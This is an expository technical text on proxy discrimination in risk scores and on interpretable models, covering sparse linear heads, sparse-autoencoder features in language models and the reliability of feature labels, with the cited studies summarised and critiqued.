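The problem may lie in what the model predicts, even if its features are unobjectionable. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The extra care is for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicts how much a patient will cost. By industry estimates, tools of this type are used to assess about 200 million Americans a year.

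The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal access to care, which means that health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the difference would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

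The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of health. The average white patient was at the 50th percentile of risk and the average Black patient at the 52nd. Black patients' costs were also about 12% higher, so the scores looked reasonable as predictions of cost. But Black patients had 58% more active illnesses.

If the outcome is a stand-in, a shorter formula can actually be better. Suppose the police detect half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. In both places, people commit two offences a year on average, but individual rates vary widely. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, were both arrested twice last year. If individual rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 2, a standard choice for such data, the expected numbers for next year are:

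| Neighbourhood | Expected arrests | Expected offences |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Lightly policed | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The person in the heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again but probably commits fewer offences, since it takes fewer offences there to be arrested twice. Adding neighbourhood to the formula therefore improves its predictions of arrest but makes it wrongly rank this person as the more frequent offender of the two.

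Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that leaving a feature out of a linear model improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other features, that feature correlates with the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions. They tested the idea on the records of 25,918 felony arrests, but simulated how many offences the arrested people later committed because the true numbers are unknown. Leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions in some simulations and worsened them in others, depending on the assumed link between neighbourhood and crime.

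The answer was clearer in health data because they include a measure of actual illness. Using a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. A model with 128 features is still not short, but the result shows that removing the right features can partly correct for a poor choice of outcome to predict.

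### Testing for proxies

The simplest test is to train a second model to predict the missing variable from the features that remain. Applied to all the features at once, it would detect the nine weak clues as easily as the postcode. Many lenders check one feature at a time instead, which would miss them. The measures below are for the two equal groups in the loan example:

| Feature | Matches the group | Correlation | Odds of A to B when the feature indicates A | Association (0 to 1) |
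|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 90% | 0.8 | 9 to 1 | 0.36 |
| One weak feature | 70% | 0.4 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.06 |
| Majority of nine weak features | 90% | 0.8 | 9 to 1 | 0.36 |

Average measures such as correlation can also miss a feature that reveals the group only for a few people. Nirek Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a feature with one narrow range of values in which about 91% of people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population. The feature's overall correlation with group membership was only 0.02. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes dividing each feature's values into regions and flagging the feature if the group's share of any region reaches a threshold:

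threshold = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population and B is the strength of evidence required. The lender chooses B, which multiplies the odds that a person belongs to the group, so the same standard applies to large and small groups.

Which variables the test flags depends on the choice of B. With two equal groups and B = 19, the value in most of Sharma's simulations, the threshold is 95%, and the postcode in the loan example would pass. With B = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the test would flag the postcode but none of the nine weak features. Sharma quotes an earlier study of lenders in which practitioners complained that regulators gave no concrete guidance on such measures.

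All of these tests measure information in the features, but a model may not use that information. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017) describes a bank that chooses among four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black postcode, its rule is unrelated to race even though the postcodes predict race well.

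Their own test therefore requires that some part of the model's calculation both be strongly associated with the protected variable, on the scale in the last column of the table, and influence the result. They measure influence by replacing the part's value for one person with its value for another person chosen at random, and recording how often the decision changes. If a bank refuses everyone in an A-type postcode, the association is 0.36 and the influence is 50%, since a random person's postcode is of the other type half the time.

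Looking inside the calculation can also expose a disguised use of race. Suppose a bank offers loans to people in white postcodes who want one and to people in Black postcodes who don't. If half of each group wants a loan, the bank approves both groups at the same rate. Comparing outcomes would therefore not reveal the use of race, but Datta and colleagues' test would detect the step that sorts postcodes by race.

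Researchers tried a test for proxies on about 48,000 census records, using income predictions as stand-ins for loan decisions. They deleted gender and trained a decision tree, whose first split was on "relationship", a feature with values including "husband" and "wife". The test can miss many different weak proxies scattered through a large model, and a designer can deliberately evade it. People must still decide whether using a proxy is acceptable. In another data set, for example, the strongest proxy for gender was unemployment, which a lender might have good reason to consider.

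*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) extended the approach to weighted sums. Its method searches for a part of the sum that correlates closely with the protected variable and influences the prediction, so several terms can count as one proxy. The search still requires data on the protected variable, which lenders often have to estimate from surnames and addresses. It also can't detect a poorly chosen outcome, such as cost used in place of health.

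Removing a flagged feature can reduce accuracy, so Sharma instead trains a neural network or a set of decision trees to calculate a correction from the other features and adds it to the flagged one. On Californian census data, removing education lowered the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. The neural network's corrections avoided between 51% and 89% of that loss at the settings that clearly weakened the proxy. Such corrections are a poor remedy for a model that people are supposed to read, because education plus a neural network's correction is an opaque feature. Sharma also suggests capping the length of a credit history so that it reveals less about age, and a loan officer could easily understand that change.

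### Are proxies easier to contest in a short formula?

Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that a transparent model's fairness is easier to debate than a secret one's, whichever definition of fairness people prefer. Their analysis of COMPAS illustrates the difficulty of judging a secret model. ProPublica had concluded that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history, but ProPublica's regression assumed that the score changed linearly with age.

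The developer's documentation also described a straight-line relationship between age and the score. To check this, Rudin, Wang and Coker looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history. The lowest general score fell by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that. After subtracting this curve, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race. Because the formula is secret, they had to infer how it used age and can't confirm their reconstruction.

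Naming a feature also makes it easier for critics to object to it. Rudin, Wang and Coker point to a COMPAS question about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, which they consider a direct proxy for social and economic status. That question is one of 137 inputs, and it would be hard to overlook in a formula with only three. A published formula also gives auditors the access to the calculation that they need to run Datta and colleagues' test.

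An experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, gives this argument some support but also shows its limits. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier, a readable set of if-then rules, that used race and gender but neither of the features the students most wanted to include. They also wrote three other sets of rules that imitated the classifier's decisions, and presented these as explanations of it.

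Each of 41 students saw either the classifier itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| What students saw | Agreement with the classifier | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
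| Explanation with only the two wanted features from these four | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Lakkaraju and Bastani say that such explanations are possible because other features can reconstruct race and gender. High agreement could also mean that race and gender seldom changed the classifier's decisions, and the agreement figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

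Rudin would take this as a reason to show people the model itself instead of an explanation, and students who saw the actual rules did reject them. But the last explanation in the table is also a complete set of rules, so a court could adopt it as its model. The rules would then accurately describe how the model decides, without mentioning race or gender. The model would make the same decision as the rejected classifier in 98.2% of cases, and the students' answers suggest that most of them would approve it. To find out whether it treated Black and white defendants differently, the court would have to record defendants' race and compare the decisions for each group.

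## What does a short final layer on a neural network's features explain?

People defined the inputs to the bail, loan and hospital formulas. A sparse head instead scores each possible answer using a few features learned by a neural network. The reader can see which features count towards an answer and by how much, but still has to find out what those features represent.

### Building a sparse head

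Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, introduced a practical way to do this for large networks:

1. Take a trained network, freeze everything except the last layer, and record the learned features for every training example.
2. Standardise each feature.
3. Fit a new last layer with the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, at a series of penalty strengths. The strongest gives an empty model and the weakest a dense one.
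4. From this series, choose the sparsest model whose accuracy on validation data is within 5% of the best.

Standardising matters because learned features have no natural units. A network could double one of its features and halve the corresponding weight without changing any prediction. A penalty on the raw weights would therefore favour features that happen to have large values.

Wong and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's ordinary, dense final layer gives each class a weight on each of 2,048 features, or about two million weights. They found accurate sparse layers that used only about 20 features per class. The one they chose to study was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the dense layer. For classifiers that detect toxic comments, fewer than ten features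 were enough.

A simpler approach would be to keep the dense layer and list its largest weights, much as lenders give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Wong and colleagues tested this by restricting each layer to its top features (ten for photographs, five for film reviews) and then to all the others:

| Task and layer | Accuracy with all features | Top features only | Remaining features only |
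|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Photographs, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews, dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

With only its five largest weights, the dense layer classifies film reviews about as accurately as a coin toss, so those weights explain almost nothing about how the full layer classifies them. The sparse head's five largest weights account for all of its accuracy.

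### What annotators could predict

To test whether people understand a sparse head better, Wong and colleagues recruited untrained annotators online. In each task, an annotator saw pictures of five randomly chosen features that the model used to recognise a class, along with the features' weights, but did not know which class it was. The annotator then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model assigned the highest probability of belonging to the class, whether or not it did.

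Across 1,000 tasks, annotators chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse head and 36% with the dense layer. Guessing would give 33%. The margin of error was about three percentage points, so pictures of the dense layer's features helped them little or not at all.

The annotators simulated the model only loosely, since they compared pictures and did no arithmetic. Someone can match a feathery texture to a photograph of a bird without being able to say what the feature detects or whether it also responds to something else. The annotators were also wrong more than a third of the time when choosing among three photographs.

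The gap between the two layers has more than one possible cause. Five features are a large part of a sum with about 20 terms but a tiny part of one with 2,048, so annotators would probably have done better with the sparse layer even if its features were no clearer. Some evidence suggests that its features are also more sensible. For the class "quill", they included a feather-like texture and a glass bottle. In the film-review model, the dense layer's second most prominent feature for positive reviews responded to negative words.

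Pictures of a standard network's features are often hard to make out, so Wong and colleagues took the pictures in their main paper from networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

### A bias that had changed direction

The paper's most persuasive use of a sparse head concerns two versions of a toxic-comment classifier. Researchers had found that the first version treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and they trained a second version to remove this bias.

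Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse head to each version and looked at the words that most strongly activated the features the head used. In the first version, identity words made up 27% of the words shown for features that counted towards toxicity. In the second, none of the words for such features were identity words, but 43% of the words for features that counted against toxicity were, so the training had reversed the bias instead of removing it.

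The researchers checked this by adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the second version had classified correctly. With the sparse head, this changed 74% of the verdicts to non-toxic. In the printed examples, the scores moved only from just above the 0.5 threshold to just below it, so the word's effect may have been small in many cases.

The same edit changed the original dense classifier's prediction 62% of the time. The sparse head had therefore exposed a fault in the original model, but the two classifiers did not behave identically. A developer who deploys the sparse head can read the last step of the actual calculation. But if the developer keeps the dense layer and uses the sparse head to explain it, the explanation comes from a second model that only approximates the first. Rudin objects to this arrangement.

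### Five features per class

Twenty features per class is still a lot to examine, and a head can use a different 20 for each class. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) therefore also limits the total number of features. Its sparse low-dimensional decision model (SLDD-Model) uses an average of five features per class from a pool of 50.

They train the network with an extra loss term that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the image. They then select 50 features, fit a sparse layer with Wong and colleagues' software, and retrain the rest of the network with that layer fixed. The resulting model kept 97% to 100% of the original accuracy on four data sets of birds, cars and aircraft. On ImageNet, it was 72.8% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the dense network.

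Retraining the network can make a sparse head much more accurate. With at most five features per class, a sparse head on the frozen ImageNet network was only 58.0% accurate. The SLDD method, which retrains the network, reached 76.7% with five features per class when it could draw on all 2,048 features. But retraining changes the features to suit the sparse head, so the result is a new classifier. A developer can't use it to find out what was wrong with the old one, as they could with the head on the frozen toxicity classifier.

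Later versions simplify the weights. *Q-SENN* (2023) restricts them to three values: zero, a fixed positive number and its negative. In *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), every weight is 0 or 1, and every class has exactly the same number of features, usually five. An optimisation program chooses features that correlate with their classes but are not too similar to one another, and it never gives two classes the same set. For a ResNet-50 trained on 200 bird species, the heads compare as follows:

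| Model | Features per species | Features in total | Permitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 2,048 | 2,048 | Any |
| Sparse head on a frozen network | About 5 | 809 | Any |
| SLDD-Model | About 5 | 50 | Any |
| Q-SENN | About 5 | 50 | −α, 0 or α |
| QPM | Exactly 5 | 50 | 0 or 1 |

With weights of 0 and 1, a class's score is simply the sum of its five features. If two classes share four of them, those four cancel when we subtract one score from the other:

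score of A − score of B = A's fifth feature − B's fifth feature

In Norrenbrock and colleagues' example, the model tells a Rottweiler from a Doberman entirely by a feature on the head. A reader doesn't have to interpret negative weights or compare the sizes of weights. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) makes pairs of classes that differ in one feature more common, and keeps about 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary network. For instance, it separates two cowbird species by a red eye. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts the approach to large, general-purpose image networks.

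These models make the formula about as simple as possible, so most of the remaining difficulty is in understanding the features. With 50 features and five per class, each feature is used for an average of 20 of the 200 bird species, or 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The designers hope that each feature will detect something its classes have in common. But training rewards a feature for being active on all of its classes, and a feature can achieve this by detecting several unrelated things.

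Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, found that this happens routinely. They trained QPM on a mixture of bird and car photographs, and many features responded to both. To separate a feature's meanings, they recorded which units in the network's earlier layers were active on the images that triggered it, then grouped images with similar activity patterns. This split every shared feature cleanly into a bird part and a car part, although the method had no information about which data set each image came from. The average feature had 2.6 meanings on birds alone and 4.9 on ImageNet.

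Splitting the features also improved the alternatives the model ranked below its top class. A classifier can return a list of classes long enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. With that probability set to 88% on ImageNet, the split model's lists were about two-thirds as long as before, because a car part no longer raised the scores of bird classes.

The split is less informative about the model's first choice. Norrenbrock and colleagues' method selects the meaning that applies to a photograph by finding which of the feature's classes scores highest in the unsplit model. If that class is a gull, the method reports the meaning that goes with gulls, so that meaning isn't separate evidence that the bird is a gull.

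### Classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features

For language models, researchers often build the features in a separate step. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, and a single number often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then usually have another language model write a short label for each feature, based on passages that activate it.

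To classify documents with these features, an analyst summarizes each feature's activity in a document as one number, such as its highest value anywhere in the text, and fits a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to these numbers. The standard comparison is a dense probe, a linear classifier that uses the neural network's original activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) is one of the main comparisons between classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features and dense probes. It found that the classifiers were about as accurate as the probes but no better, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026). The case for using these classifiers therefore depends on whether people can understand them.

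A short final layer can suggest hypotheses about a collection of texts. Movva and colleagues (2025) found that a feature labelled "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted more engagement with news stories, and that one about food safety predicted lower restaurant ratings. Researchers can test these hypotheses on new data without knowing how the language model works. A wrong label may waste their time, but the test should reveal the error.

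Dugan and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text in this way. They kept only features whose labels allowed a language model to predict fairly well how active the feature would be in other documents. They compared several detectors, all trained on the same collection of human and AI texts:

| Detector | AUC on similar texts | AUC on a new test set | AI texts caught in the new set, at 5% false alarms |
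|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso on 930 grammar and style features | 0.82 | 0.78 | 34% |
| Language model retrained as a detector | 0.998 | 0.86 | 53% |
| Labelled features of the retrained model | 0.99 | 0.82 | 49% |
| Labelled features of the original model | 0.97 | 0.95 | 89% |

The retrained model's features reproduce its accuracy on similar texts, but also most of its weakness on new ones. The last detector did much better on new texts. It used an autoencoder adapted to the training collection and a language model that had not been retrained for detection. It is the more useful tool, but its weights explain only its own classifications, not those of the retrained detector.

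Learned features were also unnecessary for one of the tasks. In detecting academic peer reviews written by GPT-4o, the grammar and style features scored 99.6% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed AI texts and false alarms, compared with 99.8% for the original model's labelled features. A university that wanted to explain its decisions might prefer features such as punctuation and function words, which anyone can count.

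### Does changing a feature have the effect its weight suggests?

If an engineer sets one last-layer feature of an image network to zero and leaves the others alone, the class score from a sparse head falls by exactly the weight times the feature's value. Wong and colleagues used this to investigate a sparse head's errors on ImageNet, and could correct more than 30% of them by setting a single feature to zero. For about 70% of misclassified photographs, annotators agreed that the pattern behind the wrong answer was present, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

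However, people usually want to change the photograph or the text, which can alter many features at once. In the film-review model, Wong and colleagues replaced a positive word with a negative one that pushed the same feature the other way. This reversed the sparse head's prediction 73% of the time, compared with 52% for the dense layer. The sparse head was a good guide to which edits would work, but about a quarter of them failed.

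The weights can be much less reliable inside a language model. Researchers often look for features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then try to control the behaviour by strengthening those features or switching them off. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether a feature's correlation with a behaviour predicts how changing the feature affects that behaviour.

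They studied four language models on eleven tasks, including simple arithmetic and completing sentences such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For each selected feature, they fitted a regression across prompts of the same type to predict how much the log-probability of the answer would change for a given change in the feature. They then switched the feature off and measured the actual change. They also made a prediction from the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer's log-probability would respond to a very small change in each of the model's internal numbers. The gradient can be computed in a single backward pass through the model.

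When switching off the feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression.

Most of the failures in the second result were probably predictions of no change rather than predictions in the wrong direction, so a coin toss is not a fair comparison. The regression used the feature's activity only at the last position in the text. If the feature was active only earlier, the regression predicted no change, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a failure.

 

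In three of the four models, an average of 29% to 37% of the selected features per prompt had a noticeable effect according to the gradient but almost no effect according to the regression. Across all four models, the gradient and the regression had opposite signs for 11% to 24% of features.

The regression coefficients also overstated the features' effects. Even for a change at the last position, where the features were measured, the typical effect estimated from the gradient was only 3% to 5% of what the coefficient implied. The effects of small real changes to features with large coefficients matched the gradient estimates almost perfectly.

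Guo and colleagues trace part of the gap to what they call the omitted-variable term. A regression on one feature also picks up the effects of everything that tends to change with it, but an engineer who edits the feature leaves those other things where they were. Suppose two standardised features correlate at 0.9, and the model's output is

output = −0.2 × first + 0.5 × second

A regression on the first feature alone gives it a coefficient of −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.25, even though raising only that feature by one unit lowers the output by 0.2. Leaving frailty out of the vaccine model causes the same kind of error.

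Such overlap is normal among these features. Guo and colleagues estimated that the features they selected had a median variance inflation factor between 78 and 142, depending on the model. A factor of 10 is already a common warning level.

A sparse classifier with several features holds the included ones fixed, which removes the error they would otherwise cause. It can't do this for features that the lasso dropped or activity that the analyst never recorded. When Guo and colleagues added a feature's activity at other positions to the model, its coefficient at the last position changed sign in 108 of 361 cases, even though editing the feature there had the same effect as before.

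Curved responses can also cause errors, including in estimates based on the gradient. In one of the paper's small examples, a feature is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the output is a quarter of its square. Switching the feature off lowers the output by 0.5 on average, as a regression predicts. The gradient predicts a fall of 1, because the curve is steepest where the feature is most active. In the language models, the gradient became unreliable for most selected features when they were changed by five times their highest observed activity.

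### A debugging aid

Wong and colleagues present a sparse head as a way to help designers find unexpected behaviour, not as a full account of a network. A weight can help with this without measuring an effect correctly, as long as it suggests something worth testing. In the toxicity classifier, the weights pointed to identity words, and adding one of those words to real comments confirmed the problem. Guo and colleagues similarly consider the methods they criticise useful for finding candidate features but not for predicting what an edit will do.

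This defence is convincing for developers, who can run the test and lose little if a lead turns out to be wrong. It is less convincing for anyone who wants to certify that a network is free of a fault, because the penalty may have dropped the feature that would have revealed the fault, and the head doesn't show how the earlier layers compute the features it keeps. In ResNet-50, those layers contain more than 20 million weights.

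The defence is even weaker when a head's output affects someone who can't run tests. Suppose a detector flags a student's essay and lists the labelled features that contributed most to the score. The student could ask the university to rewrite the passages in question and rerun the detector, which would show whether those passages had made the difference. Without that test, the student has to trust that each label describes what the feature responded to in the essay.

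## How far can the names given to learned features be trusted?

A feature label is a guess that somebody adds after training. If a label in the essay detector is wrong, the weight in the sparse head is still correct, but the university has given the flagged student a false reason.

### Writing and scoring labels

The oldest way to label a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most, called its top-activating examples, and look for a pattern. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests the label "mathematics". Another is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests "misspelled words".

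For image networks, researchers can also synthesise a picture. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the feature's activity until a texture or shape emerges.

A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers leave most of the labelling to language models. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI established this approach in 2023, when they had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then saw only the label and guessed how active the neuron would be on each word of a new text. The label's score measured how closely the guesses followed the actual activity. Just over 1,000 neurons had a label that scored 0.8 or more.

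Simpler tests measure only how well a label predicts whether the feature is active. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the label. Researchers can also test a label against the model's output. If "mathematics" is the right label, strengthening the feature should make the model write more about mathematics. A label can predict activity well and still fail this test, because a feature's association with a topic doesn't establish what strengthening the feature will do.

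### A label that fits every top example

An invented feature in the essay detector shows how much a label's score depends on the test. The feature is active in 1,000 of 100,000 passages. Of these, 250 contain a stock phrase of caution, such as "it is important to note", and activate the feature at 8. Another 450 contain a list of three items and activate it at 2.5, and the other 300 contain a semicolon and activate it at 2. The top 20 examples all contain a cautious phrase, so any sensible reader would label the feature "stock phrases of caution". Another 50 passages contain such a phrase but don't activate the feature.

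| Test of the label | Result |
|---|---|
| Fits the 20 top examples | 100% |
| Correctly predicts whether the feature is active, on random passages | 99.2% |
| The same, with equal numbers of active and inactive passages | 62% |
| Correlation with the feature's activity | 0.82 |
| Precision | 83% |
| Recall | 25% |

The 99.2% accuracy means little, because the feature is inactive in 99% of passages and a label that matched no passages would be right 99% of the time. The correlation is high because the cautious phrases cause the feature's strongest activity. Only the balanced test and the recall show that the label misses three-quarters of the passages that activate the feature.

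Passages where the feature is only weakly active still affect a sparse head's output, because the head multiplies weak and strong activity by the same weight. Here, lists and semicolons account for 46% of the feature's total activity. If the feature raised a student's score, the passage would usually contain no stock phrase of caution, and a student relying on the label would search the essay for something that isn't there. Showing the labeller passages from the whole range of activity would help, though the labeller might then find that the feature responds to several unrelated things.

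How much protection Dugan and colleagues got from testing their labels on other documents depends on which documents they used, as the table shows.

### Early warnings

Researchers had reason to distrust labels even before language models wrote them. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences in one data set that activated a neuron most strongly often shared an obvious theme, but the top sentences for the same neuron in another data set shared a different one. Someone who had seen only one data set would have had no reason to doubt a label based on its theme.

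Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that synthesised pictures can be just as deceptive. They altered networks so that the pictures showed whatever the researchers chose, while the networks' behaviour on ordinary photographs hardly changed. This works because synthesised pictures look so unlike photographs that a network can process the two differently. The team also found signs that even unaltered networks do this.

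Also in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the inputs that fitted its label and on no others, and found high error rates even for the highest-scoring labels. The neurons also had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

When language models both write the labels and grade them, an error that they share can go unnoticed. A low score is also ambiguous, because the label may describe a clear feature badly or the feature may have no clear pattern to describe. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive program, to help people tell these cases apart. It obtains labels from three different labelling methods and scores each label in three ways, and its users sort the features into five groups:

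| Diagnosis | What the user finds | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the pattern in the examples | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | Label |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | Label |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no common pattern | Feature |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept with no clear boundary | Feature |

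A better label would fix only the two faults in the label itself, not a fault in the features such as incoherent splitting. Incoherent splitting is particularly easy to miss because each of the two features looks fine alone. One might be active on some mathematical terms and the other on the rest, with nothing to distinguish the two sets of terms. Users therefore compare pairs of similar features before they judge any label.

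Earlier studies typically inspected about a hundred features by hand. In DECODE, people judge a small number of features and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest. DECODE first suggests typical features to judge, then features near the classifier's decision boundary, and finally features on which several classifiers disagree. Kim and colleagues tried it with three experts on 16,384 features and report that it helped the experts find failures and trace their source efficiently.

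The trial had only three experts, and their diagnoses can't be checked because nobody knows the true meaning of the features. Agreement between labellers is also limited evidence, since any number of them would agree on "stock phrases of caution" if they saw the same 20 top passages in the essay example. Kim and colleagues add the scores because they recognise that labellers can share biases, but a score is only as informative as the inputs it is based on.

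*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes how testing a label on randomly sampled words can fail for rare features. Its example is a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of words. A random sample of 1,000 words would contain no word that activates the feature about 90% of the time. Any label that fitted none of the sampled words would then get a perfect score, whether it mentioned Socrates, Los Angeles or neither.

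They also object to averaging label scores equally over all features, because a few features account for much of the activity. They measure a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total:

dominance = |activity of this feature| / Σ |activity of each feature|

Across the hundreds of autoencoders evaluated, with 4,000 to 128,000 features each, the ten most frequently active features had a median combined share of 7.8%, and in some autoencoders their share was over 30%. The dominant features were also harder to interpret than the rest and more often had near-duplicates elsewhere in the dictionary.

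Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features and all but the ten most frequent have accurate labels. The unweighted share of accurate labels would be 99.9%. Weighted by activity, it would be about 92% if those ten features had the median share of activity, and below 70% in the dictionaries where activity is most concentrated. A reader who follows the largest terms in an explanation would repeatedly encounter the mislabelled features.

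Making a dictionary sparser tends to concentrate activity further in the dominant features. Zhang and Wang found this in GPT-2 Small for 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and design. The reader then has fewer terms to examine on each input but relies more on the dominant features. A feature with a large share of the activity may not have a large effect on the model's output, because the effect also depends on what later layers do with the feature.

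### Controls for chance and for nonsense

With enough features, some will be associated with any outcome by accident. If 32,768 features had nothing to do with the tone of a film review, about 1,640 of them would still pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this by giving each feature an artificial rival, called a knockoff:

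1. Generate a knockoff for every feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but adds no information about the outcome.
2. Fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the originals and knockoffs together.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of its original's weight.
4. Keep the features for which this difference exceeds a threshold.

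A useless feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score far below their knockoffs therefore indicates how many score far above theirs by chance, and the analyst uses that number to set the threshold for selecting features.

Enkhbayar applied the test to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active of 32,768 features. The test kept 129 of these 512 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries, or about 13 features. At the chosen threshold of 0.158, the rule allows at most 11 features to have a difference of −0.158 or lower.

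The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. It concerned only whether a review was positive or negative, so a feature that detected dates perfectly would have failed. One of two features that carried the same information about tone might also have failed, since the lasso often drops one. The guarantee also assumes that a normal distribution describes the features' activity well enough, although one of the highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of inputs.

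Passing the test doesn't validate a label such as "expresses disappointment" either, because the procedure doesn't use labels. It can also select a suppressor variable, which on its own is unrelated to the outcome.

In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues gave language models random sequences of tokens (words and word fragments) and called a feature fake if it was active on more than 10% of the sequences. A feature that responds this often to meaningless text probably doesn't detect what its label describes. For five of seven models, autoencoders trained on text generated by the language model had a smaller share of fake features than those trained on web text.

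In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The labels given to the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. A label that scores well may therefore describe a pattern in the text that a language model can pick up without any training.

Cho and colleagues also trained each autoencoder twice from different random starting points and looked for features that pointed in nearly the same direction in both runs (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). With web text from the Pile dataset, 54% of features had a match for GPT-2, compared with 11% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The gap may reflect training settings as well as model size. Still, most labels for the Llama model belonged to features that a second run would not have produced, much as a lasso might have kept different predictors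 on new data.

### How correlated concepts distort the features

Correlation between concepts can make a label wrong even if the labeller makes no mistake, because the autoencoder learns distorted features. David Chanin and colleagues described one form of this distortion, called absorption, in 2024. For example, a feature appears to detect words that begin with S but is inactive on "short", where a more specific feature is active instead.

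The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the language model represents "begins with S" and "is the word short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct the model's activity on "short", and their activations add up to 2. If the feature for "short" also points partly along the S direction, it can reconstruct the same activity alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower. The lasso kept Zhao and Yu's irrelevant feature for a similar reason.

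A person who sees the general feature labeled "begins with S" can't guess which words are exceptions. If a sparse head uses that feature, it will miss "short", and the feature's weight won't show this error.

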